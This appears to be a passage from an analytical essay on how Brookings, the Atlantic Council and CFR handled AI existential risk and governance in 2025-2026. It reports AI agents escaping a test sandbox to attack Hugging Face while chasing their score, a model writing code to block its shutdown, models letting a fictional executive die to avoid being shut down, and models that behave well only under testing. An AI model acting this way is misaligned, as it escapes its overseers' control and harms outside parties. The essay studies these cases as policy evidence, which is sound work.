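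There are only two cases, but they show a difference between two skills that MacCarthy treated as one. He named a low standard, the ordinary technician, and agents that can do all of a project's engineering seem to have met it. They failed at the senior researcher's job of turning a vague question into a finding that other experts accept. If he had said in 2025 that AI was nowhere near replacing senior researchers, his claim would have held up much better. But AI that does only the engineering can still speed up the development of more capable AI, so the lower standard was more relevant for judging how much time is left.

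### When narrow systems fail

MacCarthy also wrote, in only a couple of sentences, that because current systems are narrow, their failures stay within particular domains, even when the consequences are dire. Events have tested this claim too.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LawAI (2026), a law and AI research institute, notes that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures within a few weeks. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

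This closely resembles MacCarthy's own example of the racing game, because in both cases a system pursued its score in a way its developers hadn't intended. The worst the racing agent could do was go in circles inside a game, but the agents in July had hacking skills and found a way out, so they harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The damage was still far from catastrophic, so MacCarthy was right that the harm from such failures is limited for now. But he was wrong to think that the failures stay within the domain where the system is used.

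The incident also weakens his 2023 position that advanced AI does harm only once people put it to a specific use, because the agents did their damage during a test.

### What is left of the priority

Much of the Brookings article still holds. Alignment was unsolved in July 2025 and still is, and MacCarthy was right to tell a Washington audience that it would matter greatly. It is still reasonable to doubt that scaling alone will produce general intelligence. MacCarthy was wrong about timing, because he assumed that progress had stalled and that agents were far from doing even a technician's share of AI research.

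He gave priority to urgent harms almost entirely because of those premises. He never said which harms he meant, how many people they affected, or how much work on them would suffer if some researchers moved to alignment. He also wanted research on the misalignment of current models to continue, partly because it might offer clues to the larger problem. So he and his opponents disagreed mostly about how much effort such research deserved, and an estimate of how much time is left can settle much of that disagreement.

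*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper from December 2025, defends a similar ranking without relying on a forecast. It sorts AI risks by how strong the evidence for them is and how tractable they are, and it puts observable harms, such as those to workers, at the first level. An official could accept this ranking even if general AI were three years away. The paper's other main argument is that talk of extinction diverts regulators from the growing concentration of economic and computing power.

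But a ranking of risks by evidence has to change when the evidence does. After July 2026, AI agents escaping containment belonged among the observed risks, even if extinction remained a matter of argument. Officials could still reasonably spend most of their effort on present harms, but they could no longer justify putting off work on existential risk by saying there was plenty of time.

### The AI Equity Lab

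MacCarthy's colleagues at the Center for Technology Innovation were already working on the kind of harm he presumably had in mind. In 2023 the center launched the AI Equity Lab, a project on fairer AI led by Nicol Turner Lee. At a Brookings event in December 2024, she said she had planned the lab a year earlier to keep people thinking about equity (Brookings' *Why an Equity Lens Is Critical* (2025)). She advised the audience to keep using the word "equity", although she was unsure how the incoming Trump administration would treat the subject.

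The lab convenes groups of experts on areas such as schools, hospitals, courts and newsrooms to work out what AI could do to the people there. Turner Lee said it brought together more than 100 experts in its first year, though Brookings' *Why an equity lens is critical*, the page for the same event, gives the figure as more than 60. "We lead with the sector," she explained, because the sectors were there before the AI. The 2018 Blueprint series used much the same method. It is good at finding problems that engineers miss, but it overlooks loss of control, as the series did, because that risk doesn't belong to any one sector.

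Turner Lee argued for the work with examples of people who had already been wronged, so the argument didn't depend on a forecast. Police in Detroit arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery when she was eight months pregnant, after face-recognition software matched an image to a 2015 photograph of her. The woman in the surveillance video wasn't pregnant. A company that scores tenants for landlords had just settled a lawsuit for $2.2 million, after a Black woman with a housing voucher accused it of discrimination.

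She described such cases as the work of "rogue AI systems". In writing on catastrophic risk, a rogue system is one that its operators no longer control. The Detroit software was doing the job the police had given it, but badly. The police could have stopped using it at any time, so the two kinds of problem need different remedies.

The lab has also begun to use the language of AI safety. It runs a series called "AI safety and the global majority", which aims to counter Western-centric assumptions in the field, according to Brookings' *The AI Equity Lab*. The lab's founder, Nicol Turner Lee, gave evidence to a House subcommittee in September 2025 for a hearing on the future of AI (Turner Lee, 2025, *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*).

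### Who paid for Brookings's AI work

Three foundations made earmarked grants for this and other AI work at Brookings in 2025. The MacArthur Foundation gave the largest, $2 million over two years for the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, and another $500,000 for the Center for Technology Innovation (*Brookings Institution*). The Ford Foundation gave $400,000 for work on AI and labour (*Core support for AI and labor initiative*, 2025). The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $350,000 to the Equity Lab itself (*As the World Races to Accelerate AI*).

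These grants total $3.25 million, and none of their stated purposes mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. MacArthur's larger grant covers five areas: democracy, the economy, the benefits of AI, geopolitics, and "Innovations and Future Capabilities". The last comes closest, because it could include work on frontier models.

Brookings probably got money for equity because it already offered work on that subject, and the money then made it easier to continue. The funding doesn't show that the foundations chose the subject. Turner Lee was writing about biased algorithms by 2019. The MacArthur Foundation began with small grants that matched this work, including $44,000 in 2021 for a meeting on civil rights and national AI strategy and $40,000 in 2022 for an "anti-racist framework" for AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation was also willing to pay for work on other subjects. Its 2025 grant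 list includes $400,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology to evaluate risks from the advance of large language models and $250,000 for the Munich Security Conference to study global security risks from AI.

### Tom Wheeler on market power

Tom Wheeler spent these years writing about which companies would control AI. On a Brookings panel in December 2025, he warned that three companies held two-thirds of the computing power for AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reported. The following May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argued in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure would determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large firms built the applications. In November, Wheeler (2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railroads could let the dominant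 firms absorb their rivals.

Wheeler made the same complaint about the Trump administration's national AI framework in *The empty national AI policy framework*, calling a policy concerned with outcomes but not with who controls them wishful thinking. By control he means companies' power over everyone else, which democratic institutions could take back by writing the rules. Whether companies can control their own systems is a separate question that better competition law would do little to resolve.

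The note below that article lists Google, Amazon and Meta as general donors to Brookings, so this is another case of a Brookings scholar criticising the institution's donors.

Officials did need advice on ordinary AI law. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills before Congress and about 1,200 before state legislatures as of February 2026. He also warned that lawmakers tend to "define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". MacCarthy had made this mistake in July 2025, when he judged how far off the danger was by the faults of that summer's models.

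### Brookings returns to the question

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began saying publicly that development might be going too fast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought in 2023 that slowing down made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he now called the situation "totally different" and proposed slowing the improvement of frontier models whenever safeguards fell behind. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

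Amodei's old view was similar to MacCarthy's. Both accepted that there was a danger but thought it was too early for drastic action. Amodei explained why he changed his mind, and the July incidents were part of the background. He isn't a neutral judge because he heads an AI company, but most of the evidence he cited is public.

Brookings responded within two weeks with a podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), in which Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan joined Thomas Wright to discuss runaway AI, regulation and the race with China. The summary includes the question of whether existential fears are "overshadowing immediate threats", which repeats the distraction argument of 2023 as a question. The title places the subject within great-power competition but also treats a slowdown as a serious option.

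A few days later, Brookings published *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026), a long collection by scholars from across the institution. Its title begins with nearly the same question as that of the July 2025 article. The second question in the 2025 title was what we should do about the risks, and MacCarthy's answer was mainly to work on other things first. The second question in the new title is whether regulation can prevent the threat, and according to its summary, the collection will address which regulatory actions are "necessary". That is a clear change of emphasis. Existential risk was also the assigned subject, unlike in the 2018 and 2023 collections.

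MacCarthy seems to have changed his view as well. In 2026 he wrote an op-ed for Tech Policy Press which, as Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation* describes it, was on the need for more legal measures "within the AI development process". Such measures can regulate a model before anyone has put it to a specific use, which he saw no need for in 2023. If he did change his mind, that fits the idea that he had judged the evidence sincerely and then revised his judgement.

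The White House's position can't explain the change, because President Trump was resisting a slowdown at the time. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report published by The Times of Israel, listed his opposition among the main obstacles, along with commercial competition and rivalry with China. But other officials were interested, and in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam had given the keynote at an event CSIS held with LawAI on the containment failures. The hacking incidents and the public argument among company heads probably did more to prompt the September pieces than the steady improvement in test scores, since METR's figures had already been rising for a year when Brookings put the question to scholars across the institution.

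## The Atlantic Council's response to Mythos and its 2026 AI commission

Brookings asked scholars from across the institution about existential risk in September 2026. That April, Atlantic Council president Frederick Kempe had written that Anthropic's AI model Mythos was a more important warning than the war then going on around Iran. In June, the Council's new AI commission, which included Kempe, treated Mythos mainly as a reason for the United States to stay ahead.

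### What Mythos could do

METR put Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it was the model's skill at hacking that alarmed banks and governments. Kempe's column for the Atlantic Council cites reports that Mythos could, without human help, find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws in systems that support finance, communications and critical infrastructure.

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's makers, who have therefore had no days to fix it. An attacker who finds one can break into any machine running that software until the makers write a fix and the machine's owner installs it. A large bank might install it within days, while a small water utility with old equipment might need months. AI systems had found such flaws before. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein's 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes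 Yoshua Bengio as saying in December 2025 that advanced systems had begun discovering them in large numbers.

Defenders and attackers need the same skill, so it matters who gets such a model first. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of what it could do. If the people who maintain important software get it first, they can repair flaws before criminals or hostile governments have a comparable model. That head start lasts only until another developer catches up, and a senior US official told Kempe that OpenAI and Google were not far behind. The decision to restrict access was Anthropic's own, and Goldstein points out that the United States had no federal standards for reporting or disclosure on AI safety.

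### Kempe's warning

The Atlantic Council published Kempe's column *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning of our time* on 30 April 2026. He argued that wars like the one around Iran are deadly but familiar, so governments know how to deter an enemy and limit escalation. He thought they had no established methods for handling AI, which could give whoever used it first a large advantage in cyberspace and on the battlefield. He added that elected leaders did not understand the systems they were supposed to regulate.

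Kempe also reported that central bankers and other financial leaders, who visited the Council that month during the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, raised Mythos in private as often as slow growth, energy prices or debt. Outsiders can't check this, and the president of a think tank has reason to advertise whom he talks to. If his account is accurate, the Council's audience was asking about Mythos when Kempe wrote about it. But the model was also new evidence of danger, so readers can't tell from the column whether he was responding to the bankers or to Mythos itself.

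The column lists four "generational risks": the use of biology as a weapon, the erosion of truth by synthetic media, the concentration of power in a few countries or companies, and the loss of jobs faster than people can adapt. The first is a catastrophic risk. Loss of control over AI is not on the list, although Mythos was alarming partly because it could work without human direction. Kempe worried about what "super-empowered evildoers" might do with AI. In 2020, David Bray had similarly called new technologies tools whose effects depend on human choices.

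Kempe had also written about AI in a November 2025 column, *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*. Its summary describes the most consequential technology race since the start of the nuclear age, with "algorithms instead of atoms" as the weapons. In April he asked whether the United States and its partners should treat AI as a race "to be won at any cost", or as a force that needs new rules, more international cooperation and perhaps new institutions. He didn't answer directly, but he warned that it had taken two world wars to produce the United Nations and NATO, and that AI might not allow that much time.

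Mythos seems to have made him less comfortable with the idea of a race, or at least one without rules. He may partly have changed his emphasis, since in April he still worried that China was moving quickly to gain a strategic advantage from AI.

### A commission planned before Mythos

The Atlantic Council (2025) announced its GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence on 5 November 2025, about five months before Mythos became public. Kempe said the commission's mission was to deliver strategies to "secure US leadership". Senator Todd Young, a Republican and one of its honorary co-chairs, wanted to ensure that "we beat China in the global technological race". His Democratic colleague John Hickenlooper spoke instead of an AI future "that serves humanity". The Council had already chosen the commission's six subjects: innovation, supply chains, energy, government use and oversight of AI, talent,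 and alliances. The commissioners therefore had a goal and an outline before Mythos appeared, and none of the six subjects was devoted to the dangers of the most capable models.

The final report lists 19 commissioners. Thirteen work for technology or industrial companies: Amazon Web Services, AMD, Anthropic, Arista Networks, Atlassian, Cisco, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, Siemens and Snowflake. Three represent the Council, and the other three are a lawyer, a consultant and the head of the Mozilla Foundation. The 19 do not include the two co-chairs, Ron Ash of Accenture Federal Services and Kemba Walden of the Paladin Global Institute, or the four honorary co-chairs from Congress, two from each party.

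Representative Suzan DelBene was an honorary co-chair of both the 2021 and 2026 commissions, and John Goodman, a co-chair in 2021, returned as a commissioner. In his June column for the Atlantic Council, Kempe described the members as leaders from government, academia and industry, but none of the 19 is listed with a government or university post. He also calculated that the commissioners' companies were worth nearly $18 trillion, about a quarter of the US stock market.

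Judging by the job titles in the Atlantic Council's announcement, six of the 13 company representatives worked in public policy, government affairs or external affairs, and two more dealt with public-sector customers. Two others worked on the responsible or ethical use of AI. One of them, Rachel Gillum of Salesforce, had praised President Biden's executive order in 2023 for concentrating on immediate risks. None of the 13 had a title in AI safety research.

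Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, represented the company on the commission. Anthropic had made Mythos, and its chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the commissioners almost certainly knew the argument about loss of control. But Meta also had a seat, and none of its leaders had signed the statement. The commission's leaders claimed "cohesion, consensus, and shared purpose", and a text that both companies can accept is unlikely to include much about extinction.

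### How danger enters the report

The Atlantic Council commission published *US leadership in the age of AI* on 1 June 2026. In the opening letter, Ash, Walden and executive director Graham Brookie count about 18 new frontier models during eight months of work. They describe the release of models like Mythos as perhaps the most consequential event of that period.

Council staff and contributors wrote the chapters. Brookie and Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the Council's technology programmes, wrote the one on overall findings. They argue that because new models could transform hacking, keeping the American lead is "essential, buying time" for governments, companies and allies to strengthen their defences. If an adversary got such abilities first, the result "could prove catastrophic". Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles took the American model that had worried the central bankers as a reason for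 American companies to keep building more capable ones.

Existential risk appears in the same chapter, under public trust. Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles cite surveys in which 38 per cent of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with at least 79 per cent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. They write that the United States can't compete effectively if Americans mainly see AI as a threat to jobs, children, energy bills and the environment, and as a source of "existential risks such as catastrophic or uncontrolled forms of warfare". They call these concerns real and say officials should manage them, but they don't consider how likely such a war is or what might start one. They treat the public's fear as harmful because it slows progress on national goals.

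This was also the part of the report that struck Kempe most. In his June column, the Atlantic Council president described graduating students booing speakers who mentioned AI, and thousands of people in Salt Lake City protesting against a planned data centre. He mentioned the commission's remedy of prioritizing uses of AI that visibly help people, such as better public services and medical treatments. He didn't discuss Mythos in the column, though a month earlier he had called it the most significant warning of our time.

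DeBlanc-Knowles and Ryan Pan discuss frontier models in a single paragraph of the innovation chapter. They mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and the spread of AI agents. They also describe the work of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' safety body that hired Chris Meserole from Brookings, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that had carried out more than forty evaluations of frontier models. The energy chapter, by comparison, is detailed enough to include a calculation that the water needed for one hamburger would supply about 71,000 ChatGPT searches.

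The Atlantic Council report argues for safety testing as a way to protect adoption. Without trust, it says, the public and institutions may stop taking up AI, and a serious failure could set the industry back by years. That is probably true, and it is a sensible way to persuade an executive from Nvidia or Meta. A company's reason for paying for a test doesn't change which faults the test can catch.

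But the reason for testing affects which tests people run and what they do with the results. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model behaves well only when it can tell someone is testing it. No customer knows about the model, so public trust is intact, and announcing the finding would damage it. Someone who values testing because it helps adoption has little reason to publish the result, while someone worried about loss of control would want every other developer to know. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also being tested, not used by customers.

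In the chapter, the commission called for proper funding of the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to share computing power. This could help research on loss of control, whatever the motive. According to a Stanford report cited by DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan, academics with access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands. The shortage holds back work with no immediate commercial use, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The programme was getting about $30 million a year, around 7 per cent of what a task force set up by Congress had recommended.

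In the chapter on allies, Mark Scott and Pan discuss loss of control itself, writing that AI agents make highly automated decisions that "risk undermining human control to a greater degree" than earlier models did. They propose that the United States and its allies share information about AI risks in real time, and that Washington and London give other countries the results of their model evaluations. These are useful ideas, but the danger they put first is that adversaries will export their own standards if the United States doesn't lead on safety.

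In the last chapter of its report, the commission also asks what would happen to mutual defence if automated systems made life-and-death decisions faster than allied governments could consult each other. Brookings had worked through scenarios of this kind with Chinese participants in its talks with Tsinghua University. The commission treats the question as one for the United States and its allies.

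### The governance recommendations

Coley Felt and Pan wrote the chapter on governance, which has six recommendations:

- a federal framework of mandatory and voluntary standards, covering risk tiers, procurement, data, transparency and the reporting of incidents
- use of AI by federal agencies as an example to states and companies
- faster government purchasing of AI, with continuous evaluation
- training for the officials who adopt and oversee AI
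- AI policies that support defence and allies, including shared testing and coordinated export controls
- rules that balance innovation, security and strategic influence

Only the first could do much about frontier risk. Mandatory incident reporting would have been valuable a month later, when several laboratories had to explain how their agents had escaped. Risk tiers could put the strictest duties on the most capable models. But in the Atlantic Council report, Felt and Pan don't say which models belong in the top tier, or what a developer should have to do before releasing one or using it internally. They warn that a badly designed federal law could override state rules that protect civil rights and public safety, which is a fair concern about present harms.

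In 2021 the Council's commissioners could have said that no agency existed to receive a recommendation on testing advanced AI. By 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already evaluating models in collaboration with companies, so the commission could have asked Congress to make such tests compulsory above some level of capability. Instead, it recommended more money for the science of evaluation and more cooperation on standards. This may be because the commission's recommendations were "directional rather than prescriptive", as Brookie and Felt describe them in the introduction. It may also have been difficult to get 13 companies to accept a duty that would fall on several of them.

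### What the Council's experts expected

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* shows how people around the Council saw AI shortly before Mythos. Council staff surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Fifty-eight per cent expected artificial general intelligence by 2036. Fifty-six per cent thought AI would have a positive effect on global affairs over the decade, down from 58 per cent a year earlier, and 32 per cent did not, up from 29 per cent. The share who named job losses and disruption from technology as the biggest threat to global prosperity rose from 6 to 14 per cent.

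Most of the respondents therefore expected the kind of system that makes people worry about loss of control to exist within ten years. They came from the Council's own network, and about half were Americans. This audience is unlikely to have considered general AI too remote to discuss.

Some of the Council's staff were more sceptical. DeBlanc-Knowles said it wasn't certain that current methods would produce general intelligence, and doubted that more data and computing power would necessarily lead to "true artificial thinking". Emerson Brooking, who works on disinformation, expected AI's growth to reach something like a ceiling soon. These opinions were reasonable, and similar to ones Mark MacCarthy had published at Brookings a few months before. They are some evidence that the Council's technology staff wrote little about loss of control because they thought the systems that might cause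 it were uncertain or far off. But the staff disagreed about this. Another Council expert thought general AI "highly likely", and added only that this needn't mean rule by killer robots.

DeBlanc-Knowles also feared that a series of accidents, on top of existing distrust, would undermine consumer confidence and slow investment. The same reasoning appears in the innovation chapter she co-wrote for the commission, so it was probably how she thought about safety, and not just wording the companies could accept.

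Trisha Ray of the GeoTech Center described the trend towards "sovereign AI" as governments saying "we need to control AI before it controls us", meaning that a country should control the technology it depends on. In her account, one feature of sovereign AI is "value alignment", meaning that models should follow a nation's ideological and constitutional rules. An alignment researcher would first ask whether developers can make a model follow any rules reliably, a problem a country could still have even if it owned all the chips and code in its AI industry.

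Ray's subject was typical of the Council's output that spring. In April the Council published an issue brief on US-EU cooperation on AI and national security, and Ray wrote about Pax Silica, the Trump administration's coalition for AI supply chains. The Council had also covered hacking for years, so it already had a programme suited to studying a model that attacks software, but none suited to studying a model that deceives its developer.

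### Does a lead buy time?

The commission's strongest argument about danger is that an American lead gives defenders time to prepare. It can be tested with invented dates. Suppose an American company builds a model that can break into common software in month 3, and a hostile state builds an equally capable one in month 11. If repairs to vulnerable systems start when the first model appears and take 12 months, they finish in month 15, leaving the country exposed for four months. The table shows how the length of exposure changes under different policies.

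| Policy | American model | Rival's model | Repairs finished | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Month 3 | Month 11 | Month 15 | 4 |
| United States speeds up by three months | Month 0 | Month 11 | Month 12 | 1 |
| United States speeds up and the rival keeps pace | Month 0 | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 |
| Export controls delay the rival by three months | Month 3 | Month 14 | Month 15 | 1 |
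| Repairs take nine months instead of twelve | Month 3 | Month 11 | Month 12 | 1 |

The second row shows the commission's argument, which works if the rival's date doesn't change. The third row shows what happens if American progress helps or provokes the rival, and some evidence suggests that it does. Goldstein reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its Claude model. A company can train its own model on answers collected this way, which engineers call distillation, and get some of the benefit of the leader's work without repeating all of it.

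In the Atlantic Council report, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan say that American laboratories still release the most capable models but that once-clear gaps "continue to narrow". On OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, the share of use going to Chinese open-source models rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent over the following year. Those models are also cheap, so their popularity isn't a measure of their capability, but nobody should plan on the United States being years ahead.

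Defenders must also use the time they get, but Sara Ann Brackett, who wrote the supply-chain chapter, describes the opposite. The government had dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacking incidents. The federal cybersecurity agency and the national database of software flaws both had backlogs or funding problems. She recommends restoring the agency and the database, replacing the board, and paying for security audits of open-source software that much of the AI industry relies on. She wants to shorten repairs, which in the table's example cuts exposure as much as a three-month acceleration does. This approach gives a rival nothing to copy or react to, and it doesn't require anyone to build a more powerful model. It is the best part of the commission's response to Mythos.

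Export controls could have a similar effect by delaying the rival. Brackett thought that controls on advanced chips had slowed China without crippling its AI industry, and noted that Washington had approved licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in early 2026. The commission wanted controls that constrain adversaries "without undermining the commercial viability of US companies". Nvidia and AMD, which sell such chips, had seats on the commission. But the commission also warned in the report's energy chapter that selling advanced chips to adversaries could raise prices for American data centres, so the chipmakers' membership evidently didn't keep out every point against their interests.

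All of this concerns attacks by a rival, which become a danger when the rival catches up. The danger of losing control begins with the first model capable of escaping, which the leader builds. In the second and third rows of the table, the American model arrives three months early. If its developer couldn't control that model, the same acceleration that can give defenders more time against a foreign hacker would leave researchers three months less to solve alignment.

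This is the most serious objection to the commission's argument, and the report doesn't answer it. A defender of the commission could reply that American companies take more care than their rivals, so it is better for them to reach the dangerous stage first. That may be right, but only if they use the lead to be careful. A company far enough ahead can hold back a release or stop to test, as Anthropic did to some extent by restricting Mythos. A government could ask it to wait longer. The commissioners discuss at length how to keep a lead, but not when the United States should give up some of it for safety.

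They might also say that a country that slows down alone loses its lead to a less careful rival. That is a good reason to want an agreement with the rival, or at least to know how far behind it is. It is a weaker reason to go as fast as possible, because a lead does little to prevent an accident at home if nobody is ever willing to use it to slow down.

### The Council on Foreign Relations on control

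The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is another generalist institution with an interest in war and diplomacy. Gordon Goldstein, an adjunct senior fellow there, had worked for a technology investment firm and written a book about McGeorge Bundy, a presidential adviser during the Vietnam War. His background would have suited the Atlantic Council, but his 2026 article is mostly about AI that people can't control.

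Goldstein divides the "crisis of control" into misuse and deception by the models themselves. To illustrate misuse, he cites an experiment with a drug-design model that normally penalised toxic molecules. When researchers rewarded toxicity instead, it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. To illustrate deception, he cites a stress test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block an attempt to shut it down. In another test, 16 models were given a fictional scenario in which an executive who planned to shut them down was trapped in a server room with his life at risk. Many of the models cancelled the safety alerts and left him to die.

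Goldstein largely accepts these results. The testers had designed the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so the results show what a model can do under pressure but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. His claim that little effort was going into the problem is better supported, as there were only about 1,100 AI safety researchers in the world. He thinks that jobs, data centres and the power of technology billionaires had crowded security out of the American debate. He calls these issues legitimate but writes that people are unlikely to "live or die based on their resolution". In 2023, critics had made the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction was crowding out present harms.

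His remedy is weaker than his diagnosis. He expects political deadlock in Washington to last for years, so he wants Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to form a coalition with common tests and reporting rules, and to pay for an independent research centre. The same companies already had the Frontier Model Forum, but he doesn't mention it or explain why a second coalition would achieve more. He criticises the industry for evaluating itself, yet he asks it to set the tests because no one else is available to do it. He does admit that the plan is unlikely to succeed.

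The Atlantic Council's commission had the better idea of who should act, since it wanted federal rules and stronger public agencies, but Goldstein gave a better account of what could go wrong. He was writing alone, for an institution that takes no positions, and didn't need the agreement of the companies he discussed. Kempe had some of the same freedom in his April column, where he asked whether AI should be a race at all, a question the commission had settled in its mission before it began work.

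Goldstein and the commission also draw on the Cold War. In the Atlantic Council report, Scott and Pan recommend uniting allies against Chinese influence over AI. Their model is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which 59 states signed under American leadership. The Soviet Union helped draft that treaty and signed it. Goldstein takes the more useful lesson, that two hostile powers limited a danger because neither wanted a disaster.
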